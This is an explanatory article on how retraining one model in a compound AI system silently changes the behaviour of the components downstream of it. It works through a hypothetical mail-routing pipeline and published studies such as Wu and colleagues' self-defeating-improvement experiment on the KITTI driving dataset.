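# How updating one trained model silently changes others in a modular AI system, and how to trace the affected paths

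## What does it mean for a model update to spread silently?

A modular AI system splits a task among several parts, with the output of one part becoming the input of another. In a self-driving car, one model may estimate how far away each point of a camera image is, and a second may use those distances to find pedestrians. Engineers usually train such models separately and replace them at different times. When they replace one, the models that depend on it receive different inputs and can start to behave differently, even though nobody has modified them. No error message appears, and the engineers often do not know which other models the update has affected.

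### Why engineers train the parts separately

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents) and external tools. The term is now used broadly, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, applies it to both multi-agent systems and language-model pipelines. Zaharia and colleagues give several reasons for building this way. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so developers add a search component to supply newer material. Training can hardly guarantee that a model will avoid some behaviour, so developers also add a filter after the model to block part of it. Improving the system's design can also be cheaper than training a larger model. In a hypothetical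 case from the same article, tripling the training budget raises a model's success rate on contest programming from 30% to 35%, while a system that samples many programs from the model and tests each one might reach 80%.

In principle, a team could train a whole chain of models jointly by passing the error of the final output back through every model. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is often infeasible in large systems. A cloud provider may own one of the models, so its customers cannot alter it. Some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, cannot pass the error back. A company may refresh a personalisation model every few hours but cannot retrain a large language model that often. A popular upstream model can also have hundreds or thousands of dependents, which makes it hard to balance their competing requirements. So a team trains its model on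 whatever the neighbouring models produce at the time, and those models later change.

### A mail system as a graph

A *component* is any part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a trained model, a search index or a routing rule. The definition includes more than models because a hand-written rule can also pass on the effect of a model update. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) similarly counts models, deterministic algorithms and tools such as databases among the building blocks. A *consumer* is a component, team or outside system that uses another component's output. Component A is *upstream* of B, and B is *downstream* of A, if A's output reaches B directly or through other components.

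A *learning update* is a change to a component's behaviour that comes from training. The term covers retraining on new data, fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), online learning (continual adjustment while the model is in use) and replacement with a newly trained version.

In a hypothetical example, a company receives mail from customers. An embedding model, E, turns each message into a vector (a list of numbers), giving similar vectors to messages with similar meanings. A search index, S, stores the vectors of past messages so that staff can look up similar cases. A complaint classifier, K, takes the vector of a new message and returns a score between 0 and 1. A router, R, sends every message that scores 0.80 or more to staff. A forecaster, F, predicts how many messages staff will have to handle, and its team retrains it each week on R's counts. Another department has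 built a dashboard, D, that reads K's scores from a log, but K's owners do not know that D exists.

| Connection | What passes along it | When |
|---|---|---|
| E → S | vectors of stored messages and of search queries | when the company extends the index, and at each search |
| E → K | the vector of a new message | at each message |
| K → R | the complaint score | at each message |
| R → F | counts of messages sent to staff | at the weekly retraining |
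| K → D | complaint scores, by way of a log | whenever the dashboard refreshes |

Wu and colleagues treat a machine-learning system as a directed graph, with one node for each model and an arrow from v to w wherever w takes v's output as input. A *dependency map* is the same kind of graph with a node for every component, including rules and indexes. E's *reachable set* contains the components one can reach from E by following the arrows: S, K, R, F and D. If K's owners drew the map from what they know, they would leave out D.

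If E(x) is the vector that E computes from message x, then the complaint score is K(E(x)) and the router's decision is R(K(E(x))). After the company replaces E with a newly trained version, E′, the score becomes K(E′(x)). None of K's parameters have changed, but its score for message x may be different.

Suppose a message about a late refund scored 0.83 with E and scores 0.78 with E′. Last week R would have sent it to staff, and this week R does not. Nothing crashes, because 0.78 is a valid score. K keeps its version number, because its owners have released nothing. *Silent propagation* is a change in downstream behaviour that an upstream update causes with no error, failed check or version change to signal it. E′ may well have a new version number, but nothing signals the change at K, R, F or D. Silent propagation is not necessarily harmful, since the new routing could be better than the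 old.

The reachable set contains the components an update could influence. The *affected set*, the components with a measured change in behaviour, can be much smaller. If E′ shifts every score slightly but no message's score crosses 0.80, K and D change while R and F do not.

Real systems can contain loops and produce varying outputs, which the simple graph does not allow for. Wu and colleagues assume a graph without loops and exclude online learning, so each update replaces one version with the next. Language-model pipelines often contain loops, for instance when a planning step repeats until it has enough material to answer. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026), a framework for such pipelines, keeps the directed graph by unrolling each loop into numbered copies, up to a fixed maximum. It also lets each node return a probability distribution over outputs, where Wu and colleagues have a single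 output. The same question can then produce different answers on two runs with no update in between, so one changed answer is weak evidence that a component's behaviour has changed.

### How a learning update differs from a code change

Programmers also replace parts of larger systems, and they have long relied on specifications to do it safely. In *Specifications* (2024), a specification describes what a component should do and how to verify its outputs. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the lack of specifications is the root cause of problems with combining trained models, and support this by comparing two systems of three parts each.

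In a system that computes taxes, one part works out the taxable income, another the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the inputs it received, so an engineer who finds a wrong return can check the parts in turn to locate the fault. Correcting one part should never make the whole system less correct. At worst, it exposes a bug that was already present elsewhere.

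The second system writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects in the picture with a confidence score for each, a language model composes 500 candidate sentences from those words, and a ranker picks one. Here Kästner and colleagues draw on a 2017 investigation by Nushi and co-workers. For a picture of a teddy bear, the detector wrongly reported a computer, with a confidence of 0.91, and the caption placed the bear on top of a computer. With the computer removed from the list and the confidence of every object really present set to 1.0, the caption got worse: it now described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. No person was on the detector's list. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the higher score for "glasses" favoured sentences with glasses in them, and that the language model found a person in glasses more plausible than a bear in glasses, though they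 grant that the cause is hard to establish. It is a single picture with a hand-made correction, so it says nothing about how often this happens. It does show that the tax-system guarantee fails here. (Whether the whole can still get worse after the downstream models have been retrained is a harder question, and Wu and colleagues call the cases where it does self-defeating improvements.)

The effects of updating a trained model are also hard to predict by inspection. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. An engineer can compare two versions of a script and work out from the text what will differ. Two versions of a model differ in their learned parameters, and inspecting those does not reveal how the model will behave. E's owners can guarantee that E′ returns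 vectors of the same length as before, but they cannot tell K's owners which messages will score differently until someone runs both versions and compares the results.

The connection from E to S is one of the cases Cesarano and Monperrus describe. A search index is valid only for the embedding model that produced its vectors, and no dependency file records this. If an operator updates the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index, the search keeps using the old vectors and returns less relevant results without any obvious error. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with ordinary software, where a mismatched dependency tends to stop the program with an error that points to the fault.

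A code change can also be silent. A function that starts to round differently, for example, still returns a valid number. Kästner and colleagues concede that most specifications in practice are informal, partial or unwritten, and that separately built software features have always interfered with each other. Their standard example is a telephone system in which call forwarding and call waiting both respond to the same call on a busy line. The difference between code changes and model updates is therefore largely one of degree. By their account, engineers can still, in principle, write down what an ordinary component should do when they need to, and so settle which part is at fault. Nobody can write down what K should do for every message it might receive. There is no agreed answer on whether 0.78 is the correct score for the refund message, and K's owners would expect some wrong scores even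 from a good model.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the language for these effects comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). The Google paper borrows the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where it means the extra maintenance work that later results from moving quickly now. Four of the paper's terms apply directly to silent propagation.

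*Entanglement* means that a model mixes its input signals, so changing the values of one input can alter the importance of all the others. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also applies it to training settings, sampling methods and data selection.

A *correction cascade* begins when a team trains a small model to correct an existing model's output for a slightly different problem. Another model may then correct the output of the first correction. Each layer depends on the one beneath it, and the cascade can reach a deadlock in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse.

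An *undeclared consumer* uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing, often through a log or a shared file. Dashboard D is one, and a change to K may harm it in ways K's owners have no reason to look for.

A *hidden feedback loop* connects two systems through the outside world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes what visitors click on, which changes how the second behaves.

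Such a loop can link systems that exchange no data, even the trading models of two rival investment firms, so a map of data connections will not show it.

Sculley and colleagues describe two cases that are even closer to the mail system. In the first, an input signal is badly calibrated, meaning that its values are systematically off, and a model has adapted to the error during training. A "silent update" that corrects the signal then suddenly affects the model. In the second, a threshold set by hand, like R's 0.80, may become invalid once the model behind it has trained on new data.

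The paper records engineering experience and contains no experiments on these effects. It supports the claim that they occur in large systems but gives no rates. Its closing questions include what the transitive closure of all data dependencies is (every direct and indirect connection, which determines the reachable sets) and whether improving one model degrades others.

### Language-model pipelines and agents

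In 2015 such systems mainly concerned companies that, in the words of Sculley and colleagues, might run "dozens or hundreds of models" at once. Language models have since spread the pattern much more widely. In 2024 Zaharia and colleagues reported that, by a count at the data company Databricks, 60% of language-model applications used some form of document retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. Nilayam and Nayak now call graphs of language-model calls the dominant architecture for production AI, but give no count. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad and Arora, 2026) describes the platform for AI agents at the software company Salesforce, where one request may involve an embedding model, a language model and a classifier, much as in the mail example. A typical request calls two to four models, which "evolve at different rates", and the platform handles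 about 722,000 language-model calls a day. The best figures for agents across many companies come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which found that 59% of deployed agents coordinate several models. That share is rough, because only 22 respondents answered the question and many came through the researchers' own networks. In separate interviews, 10 of 20 teams combined models, and 17 of the 20 relied on closed-source models, whose training a provider controls. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already keep old models running beside the new ones, because a newer model can break a workflow built around its predecessor.

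## How does a change in one model reach components nobody touched?

An update can reach other components by seven routes. A changed score, vector, piece of text or category passes to connected components as soon as the new version runs. If two components share parameters, a change to those parameters can alter both at once. A change can also spread more slowly, through training data or people who react to the system's output. One update often takes several of these routes.

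### A shifted score meets a fixed threshold

Suppose the owners of K, the complaint classifier, find that it is overconfident. Only 64% of the messages it scores at about 0.80 turn out to be complaints. They recalibrate K by squaring every score, so 0.80 becomes 0.64. Squaring preserves the order of numbers between 0 and 1, so K ranks the day's 10,000 messages as before, and any test based on ranking gives the same result.

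R still compares each score with 0.80. Before the change, 600 messages a day scored at least that high. Now a message reaches 0.80 only if its old score was at least 0.894, because 0.894 squared is about 0.80, and only 350 messages a day meet that condition. R therefore sends 250 fewer messages a day to staff, even though its code hasn't changed.

Whether that is a fault depends on why someone chose 0.80, which R's settings don't record. If they chose it because staff can handle 600 messages a day, R needs a new threshold of 0.64. If staff were supposed to see only messages at least 80% likely to be complaints, R is now working as intended for the first time.

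OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its models that detect harmful text and images, describes a real counterpart of K and R. It suggests using the models' results to filter content or to route a request for review. A copy of OpenAI's guide on a third-party site warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. The current model's name ends in "latest" and has no version number, so the scores that a developer's code compares with a threshold can change even when the code stays the same.

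### The same meaning in different vectors

The numbers in a vector have meaning only relative to the model that produced them. In a simplified example, the embedding model E produces two numbers per message, and K is a linear classifier with weights (1, −1). K subtracts the second number from the first and labels the message a complaint if the result is positive. E turns a refund complaint into (0.9, 0.2) and a thank-you note into (0.1, 0.8). K computes 0.7 for the complaint and −0.7 for the note, so it classifies both correctly.

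The new version, E′, swaps the two axes. The complaint becomes (0.2, 0.9) and the note (0.8, 0.1). The distance between the two messages is still 1.0, and the distance between every other pair is also unchanged, so a test that compares E′'s vectors with one another shows no difference from E. But K now computes −0.7 for the complaint and 0.7 for the note. Every verdict reverses, so a classifier that was right on 90% of messages is now right on 10%.

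Such a swap is possible because many embedding models learn from similarities alone. The basic training loss that *Query Drift Compensation* (Goswami, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses for document search contains only the cosine similarity between vectors, which measures the angle between them. Swapping or rotating the axes of all vectors together doesn't change this loss, so a model retrained from a new random start can arrive at an equally good arrangement with different axes.

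Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, measured how much updating an embedding model harms classifiers that use its vectors, using Amazon product reviews in three categories. They trained an embedding model to predict which products a user would review, then produced four later versions with more data and larger networks. They also trained small classifiers on the first version's vectors to predict other things, such as whether a user would stay active or whether a product's average rating would pass a set level. When these classifiers received vectors from the later versions, their performance fell by 22% to 31% on average. They had started at about 66 to 73 on a scale where random guessing scores 50, so the drop left them little better than guessing. The later versions were clearly better at predicting reviews, and keeping the first version would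 have reduced performance on that task by 26% to 28%.

The loss was much smaller, 5.5% to 7.5%, when Hu and colleagues made each new version by fine-tuning the previous one. Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters, so it tends to keep the old axes roughly in place. It also rules out a change of architecture, and the fine-tuned versions did worse on the original task. Training methods that deliberately keep vectors compatible can do better on both counts. When the new vectors were longer than the old ones, the uncorrected test cut them to the old length. Many real systems would instead stop with an error, so the failure would not be silent.

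The axis swap shows how an unchanged classifier can fail completely, but real updates are more complicated and usually harder to repair. If an update only rotated the vectors, one could find the rotation and undo it. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair on 14 pairs of different embedding models. For each pair, they fitted the rotation that best mapped the new model's document vectors onto the old model's. Searching the old vectors with rotated queries recovered between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds), with a median of 60%. Even for the most similar pair, the rotated vectors differed from the old ones by more than half the old vectors' overall size.

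A search index has the same problem with stored data. S still holds the vectors that E computed, including (0.9, 0.2) for the old refund complaint. A staff member now searches with a similar complaint, which E′ turns into (0.2, 0.9). The stored complaint is 0.99 from the query and the stored thank-you note is only 0.14 from it, so S returns thank-you notes. The company also keeps adding new messages with vectors from E′. Searches for a refund complaint will find these recent ones, so the results look plausible even though the older ones are missing.

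It is less certain how much a stale index loses in practice. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) searched an index of one million items using uncorrected queries from a newer model. On three text collections, the search kept 59% to 72% of the recall that a rebuilt index would give, but only 21% when the old model was of a much older and simpler kind. These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose searches often kept less even with a fitted rotation. The two papers define correct answers differently. Vejendla uses the new model's own nearest neighbours, while Zhao and colleagues use human judgements of relevance. The main text models Vejendla compared also produce vectors of different lengths, so the uncorrected result depends on how one matches the lengths. Planning for a loss of only a third would be unwise.

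Goswami and colleagues study the case where the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one. Query vectors come from the latest version, while documents keep the vectors from the version that indexed them. They report that even rebuilding the index with the latest version worked poorly for collections the model had learned earlier. They attribute this to query and document vectors drifting by different amounts during fine-tuning, so that the two no longer match even when the same model produces both.

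### Changed text and changed categories

One language model's output is often another's input. Suppose the mail company adds a model that summarises each message and another that drafts a reply from the summary. After an update, the summariser writes "Customer asks about refund timing" instead of "Customer demands overdue refund". Both are fair summaries, but the old one might lead to an apology and the new one to a paragraph about processing times.

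A change in output format can also affect later components. A program might look for the line "Urgent: yes" in the summary, but the new version writes "Urgency: high". If the program requires the exact field, it stops with an error and somebody fixes it. If it treats a missing field as "no", it handles every urgent message as an ordinary one, with no sign that anything has changed. A language model in the program's place would accept either line, so it wouldn't crash, but there would also be no error message to reveal the difference. Cesarano and Monperrus describe prompts as carrying undeclared assumptions about the format and structure of an earlier model's output.

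A changed category can alter not only a downstream input but also which components run. If the new summariser labels a message "question" where the old one wrote "complaint", the system may skip the reply model and send a help article. The reply model then produces no output for that message, so a comparison of old and new replies will miss the case unless someone counts the missing replies.

Nilayam and Nayak observed both effects in a company's question-answering pipeline. Its first stage includes a model that rewrites the user's question. A retrieval step finds documents, and a planner decides whether to run a tool, search again or write the answer. When they changed the rewriting model's prompt, the pipeline took a different path in 37.5% of comparisons. Usually, the reworded query brought back different documents, sometimes because of a single word, and those documents changed a category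 in the planner's output, which selected another branch.

For comparison, repeated runs on the same input took different paths in 12.9% of cases with no change to the pipeline. The increase probably overstates the effect of rewording, because the prompt changes were tested on 115 inputs close to a branching decision, whereas the repeated runs covered 500 inputs. Nilayam and Nayak also changed categories directly. Forcing the label "context sufficient" made the pipeline skip retrieval, and the path changed in 63.4% of the cases where the forced label differed from the natural one. These tests show that text and categories can carry a change through a pipeline. Because they used changed prompts and forced values, they don't show how often a retrained model would cause such a change.

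### Training on another component's output

F, the forecaster, retrains only once a week, so its forecast does not change on the day of an update. In a simplified example, F predicts the average daily count over the past four weeks, and K's recalibration lowers R's count from 600 to 350.

| Time | Messages R sends per day | F's forecast per day |
|---|---|---|
| First week after the update | 350 | 600 |
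| Second week | 350 | 537.5 |
| Third week | 350 | 475 |
| Fourth week | 350 | 412.5 |
| Fifth week | 350 | 350 |

For four weeks the company schedules too many staff. Suppose K's owners then discover the problem and restore the old version of K. R returns to 600 messages the same day, but F still predicts 350 and needs another four weeks to recover, because the update's effect remains in F's parameters. The company is now short of staff.

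Training can carry a change between larger models as well. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If they replace the teacher, the student keeps imitating the old one until its next training run. Its behaviour may then change even if its own code and settings have not. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe pipelines that record a live system's outputs and user feedback and feed them into later training. Through such a pipeline, an update that lasted only a few days can influence a model trained months later.

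### Parameters that components share

Two components can affect each other without exchanging any output. Developers often leave a large base model unchanged and train a small *adapter*, a set of extra parameters that adjusts the base for one task. K and the summariser could run on the same base model with different adapters.

In the simplest case, the model has a single weight. The base contributes 2.0 and K's adapter contributes −0.5, so the combined weight is 1.5 and an input of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60. After retraining, the base contributes 2.6. K's adapter file is unchanged, but the combined weight is now 2.1 and the score is 0.84, which is over R's threshold. The summariser changes on the same day for the same reason. A map that shows only which outputs feed which consumers has no arrow between K and the summariser, and it omits their shared dependence on the base model unless the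 base has its own node. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an adapter works as intended only on the exact base it was trained with, and that no dependency file records this pairing, just as none records the pairing of a search index with its embedding model.

If a component has its own complete copy of the base, replacing the base does not change that copy. The change reaches the component only if developers fine-tune again from the new base, and it may then have unexpected effects. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned from a base that met a fairness criterion, such as predictions being independent of a sensitive attribute like sex. Fine-tuning could undo that property, but with worse results on other goals. Starting from such a base also changed the trade-off between performance and fairness, even when the fine-tuned models used another definition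 of fairness. Developers who test only whether a property of the base has carried over could therefore miss other effects.

### Feedback through the world

An update can also change what people do, which changes the data the system receives later. After K's recalibration, 250 more customers a day receive an automatic reply instead of one from staff. If 40% of them write again the next day, the company receives 100 extra messages a day, many of them angrier than the first. Messages like these were rare when K's owners trained it, but now make up about 1% of the total. K's scores shift again, although nobody has updated anything since the recalibration, and the next training set will include these messages.

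The loop can pass through the public web. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a language model that other companies use to write articles. If the developer later collects those articles as training data, patterns in the model's own output are fed back into it, and text may become more uniform over time. Text from other sources in the training data could weaken the effect. The example is hypothetical and includes no measurements. Such loops are hard to study because customers might have changed their behaviour anyway, and there is rarely a comparison group that never saw the update.

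### Immediate and delayed effects

The *immediate effect* of an update is the change in a consumer's behaviour while its own parameters stay frozen. For consumer K and message x, it is K(E′(x)) − K(E(x)). The *delayed effect* is the further change after the consumer has trained on the new data and become K′, which is K′(E′(x)) − K(E′(x)). Their sum is the full difference between the old system and the new one.

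In the axis-swap example, the update immediately lowers K's score for the refund complaint by 1.4, from 0.7 to −0.7. Retraining on the swapped vectors gives K′ the weights (−1, 1), which adds 1.4 and restores the old verdict. F's forecast doesn't change at first but drops by 250 after four rounds of retraining. An engineer who tested both consumers would find only K broken on the day of the update, and only F broken five weeks later, once K had been retrained.

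Changes that travel through scores, vectors, text or categories take effect immediately, as do changes to a shared base that several adapters use live. Changes that travel through training data take effect only when the consumer is retrained. Feedback through the world is also delayed, but it can reach a frozen consumer because it changes the consumer's inputs. A rule like R never retrains, so an immediate effect on it persists until somebody edits the rule.

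Retraining can restore the old behaviour only if the new upstream output still contains the information the consumer used. Swapping axes loses no information, but if E′ stopped distinguishing overdue refunds from other refunds, no choice of weights in K could recover the distinction. Hopkins and colleagues define the general case, in which upstream changes cause behaviour that no change to the downstream component can reverse, and note that the problem is worse when different organisations own the two parts.

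### A first-order formula, and where it fails

For small, smooth changes, calculus gives an estimate of the immediate effect:

K(E′(x)) − K(E(x)) ≈ J × (E′(x) − E(x))

J is K's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each of K's outputs with respect to each of its inputs, taken at the old vector E(x). The linear version of K has one output, so J is the single row (1, −1). Suppose the late-refund message had the vector (0.95, 0.12), which gives its old score of 0.83. E′ produces (0.93, 0.15), a change of (−0.02, 0.03). The formula predicts that the score will change by −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05, which matches the new score of 0.78. The formula is exact for a linear consumer, however large the change. For a nonlinear one, if J varies by at most L per unit of input, the error is at most L/2 times the square of the change's size, so halving the upstream change divides this bound by four.

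Effects multiply along a path. If another component reads K's score, one multiplies its Jacobian by K's and then by the change in E. Where several paths meet, their effects add. Hopkins and colleagues write each component as a function of the original input and of the outputs of its parents (the components that feed it directly), and sum the chain rule over those parents. They use this to explain how a prediction depends on the original input. The same expansion works for an update if one starts from the change in a model's output:

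change at v ≈ v's own change + sum over parents p of (J from p to v) × (change at p)

Here v's own change is zero unless somebody has updated v too.

Because effects add, they can cancel. Suppose a priority score is 0.6 times K's score plus 0.4 times the similarity S computes to the nearest past complaint. The update lowers K's score by 0.05 and raises the similarity by 0.06, so the priority changes by −0.030 + 0.024, or −0.006, which hardly anyone would notice. If the operators then rebuild the index and the similarity returns to its old value, the priority ends up 0.030 below where it was before the update, so fixing one path has made the total change five times as large. A single positive number per connection, such as a measured edge sensitivity, can't show this cancellation because it records the size of a consumer's change but not its direction.

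In a long chain, errors in the Jacobians also build up. Each organisation can usually estimate only the Jacobian of its own component, and others must multiply the estimates together. Hopkins and colleagues proved a tight bound on the resulting error. This bound can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations of trees of small neural networks trained on synthetic data, the multiplied estimates agreed less with an estimate made directly on the whole system as the trees became deeper and wider.

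The formula also fails at a threshold, for a different reason. R outputs 1 for a score of at least 0.80 and 0 otherwise, so its derivative is zero on both sides of 0.80 and undefined at 0.80. For the late-refund message, the formula multiplies a change of −0.05 by zero and predicts no change in R's output, but the output falls from 1 to 0. After K's recalibration, the formula would predict no change for any of the day's 10,000 messages, even though 250 of them no longer reach staff. To predict that number, R's owners need a count of the messages whose old scores lie between 0.80 and 0.894, which they can't get from any derivative.

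Branches and text cause similar trouble because a category has no derivative, and neither does a list of search results, where a document is either in the top ten or out of it. Nilayam and Nayak therefore measure distances between outputs, but these can also be misleading close to a branch. In the typical sequence they describe, the rewritten query differed by about 0.225 and the retrieved documents by about 0.367. The planner's output differed by only about 0.01, but that difference included the category that chose the branch. Multiplying the changes along the path would have given an estimate of almost no effect beyond the planner, even though the pipeline began to run different steps there.

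## Can a better model make the whole system worse, even after retraining?

Retraining a downstream model often undoes the harm that an upstream update caused, but not always. In a self-defeating improvement, for example, the upstream model does better on its own test, but the downstream model stays worse even after retraining.

### What counts as self-defeating

Let v be an upstream model and w a model downstream of it. A team replaces v with v′, and the owners of w then retrain it with the same learning algorithm, which gives w′. If L_v and L_w are the losses of the two models on their own tests (lower is better), the update is self-defeating when

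L_v(v′) ≤ L_v(v), but L_w(w′) > L_w(w) for at least one downstream w.

This follows the definition that Wu and colleagues give in words. Their formula matches it only if the arrow between the two conditions means "does not imply". With an ordinary implication, the formula would describe a downstream model that does not get worse.

The test sets and loss functions stay the same throughout, although v′ changes part of the input that w receives on its test. The axis swap that reversed K's verdicts does not meet the definition, because retraining K repaired it completely. An update can meet the definition even if it leaves the upstream loss unchanged, and one worse consumer is enough even if ten others improve. Whether the whole system is worse depends on how much that consumer matters.

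Wu and colleagues accept that a better upstream model often helps the models below it. Their claim is that nothing guarantees this.

### Why retraining may not be enough

To explain what can go wrong, Wu and colleagues compare the trained downstream model with three idealised ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the complaint classifier K and its ideal counterparts misclassify these shares of messages:

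| Classifier | With E | With E′ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, given the message itself | 4% | 4% |
| Best possible, given only the vector | 7% | 6% |
| Best linear classifier, given only the vector | 9% | 10% |
| K after training on the available examples | 11% | 13% |

Each gap between consecutive rows measures a different kind of error. *Upstream error* is the loss from working with the vector instead of the message, and here it falls from 3 points to 2. *Approximation error* is the loss from restricting K to linear classifiers, and it rises from 2 points to 4. *Estimation error* is the loss from training K on limited data with an imperfect procedure, and it rises from 2 points to 3. K therefore makes more mistakes with E′, even though E′ gives it more useful information.

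Upstream error can rise when the upstream team optimises for something the downstream model does not need. An image model trained to tell cats from dogs may improve by giving all dogs nearly identical features. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds then has little to distinguish them by, however long its owners retrain it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, in which some training techniques raised a network's accuracy on the ImageNet image collection but made its features less useful for other recognition tasks.

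Approximation error can rise when an upstream model improves, if the old model's mistakes happened to make the downstream task simpler. Suppose goods in a cold store spoil at 12°C and at −3°C but keep well at 4°C. The old temperature model wrongly reports the frozen goods as 10°C, so a downstream rule with a single cut-off at 8°C catches everything that has spoiled. The new model correctly reports −3°C, so the rule would now need two cut-offs to separate the good stock from the spoiled. Its form allows only one, so it gets worse even after retraining.

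Estimation error rises when the new upstream output requires a more complicated downstream model than can be learned accurately from the available examples. Wu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries but is trained on only six labelled points. With the old upstream model, the best boundary is simple, and six points are enough to find it. The new upstream model's points lie closer to the truth, but the best boundary between them is more complicated, and the trained classifier doesn't find it.

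These errors need different repairs. More training examples can reduce estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error, though it may then need more examples. Neither change can recover information that the upstream model has discarded. On a real task, nobody knows the best possible classifier, so engineers cannot separate the three errors in a table like the one above. They have to change one thing, such as the training data, and check whether the loss goes away.

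### When a consumer has two upstream models

A consumer that combines two upstream models can also get worse because the value of each model depends on the other. For example, a system might have eight equally likely inputs, with a1 to a4 positive and b1 to b4 negative. Models u and v both classify each input, and the consumer, w, receives only their two answers.

| Input | Correct answer | u | v | "u or v" | u′, a copy of v |
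|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | + | − | + | + | + |
| a3 | + | + | + | + | + |
| a4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| b1 to b4 | − | − | − | − | − |
| Number correct | | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With the old models, w is always right if it answers "positive" whenever u or v does. The team then replaces u with u′, which gives the same answers as v and gets 7 right on its own test, up from 6 for u. But w now receives two negatives for each of a4 and b1 to b4, so it has to give all five the same answer. Its best choice is "negative", which is wrong for a4, so the best possible downstream accuracy falls from 8/8 to 7/8. More data or a larger w would not raise that limit.

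Wu and colleagues call this kind of loss *upstream compatibility error*, the part of the upstream error that would disappear if v were the best possible match for the new u. Here it rises from 0 to 1/8, because a v that got a4 right would make the system perfect again. They suggest that predictions of advertisement clicks and of purchases could become correlated in this way, because a purchase can only follow a click. Two teams that rebuild their models on the same base model might also end up with errors on the same inputs.

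In another illustration from the same paper, u and v make opposite errors that w has learned to cancel. As written, the new u makes no errors at all, which can't be right, because w could then copy u and be perfect. The illustration works if u improves but still makes some errors. Suppose two models estimate a distance, and their errors, typically 2 m, are always equal and opposite, so their average is exact. A team then halves the first model's typical error to 1 m, but the remaining error is unrelated to the second model's. Even the best weighted average is now typically wrong by about 0.9 m.

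### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models, using the public driving dataset KITTI. In their system, two cameras mounted side by side each take an image, and a disparity model estimates how many pixels each point shifts between the two. Nearby points shift more, so a fixed formula, depth = C / disparity, turns the shifts into a cloud of 3D points. Two separate detectors use the images and the cloud, one to find cars and the other to find pedestrians. They tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

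The update changed only the disparity model's training loss, from depth error in the old version, u, to disparity error in the new version, u′. On the upstream test, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 with u to 1.21 with u′. The table shows the retrained detectors' average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough, either in three dimensions or in the view from above.

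| Task and detector | 3D, with u → with u′ | Bird's-eye view, with u → with u′ | 3D, with true disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 | 62.16 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the eighth barely moved. Every detector did far better with true disparities, so accurate distances do help. The scores fell because u′ became more accurate in some places and less accurate in others.

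The formula for depth shows why. Suppose C is 400, so points 10 m and 40 m away have disparities of 40 and 10 pixels. If the model underestimates both disparities by one pixel, it places the near point at 10.3 m and the far point at 44.4 m. The same error in disparity causes about 17 times as much depth error for the far point. Training on depth therefore gives more weight to disparity errors at distant points, while training on disparity weights them equally at all distances. Within 20 m, the average disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond that it rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2. (The caption of this breakdown swaps the two models.) Most cars in the data are relatively far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the car detectors' losses to a rise in upstream error.

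u′ may have been "better" only because its test used the same measure as its training. A test of depth might well have favoured u, but the study doesn't report one. An upstream team has to choose some test, usually without knowing what every consumer needs, and there may be no single good choice. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared perception scores on the same driving frames and found that a score weighted by risk worked best for braking decisions, while scores computed through a planning model worked best for planning.

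The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 m, where u′ was more accurate. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, however. Wu and colleagues suspected that u′ produced noisier point clouds for distant pedestrians and that these examples made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To check, they removed pedestrians beyond 20 m from the training data and retrained. Now u′ was better than u with both detectors:

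| Pedestrian detector | 3D, all distances, u → u′ | 3D, nearby only, u → u′ |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 30.53 → 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 44.10 → 46.14 |

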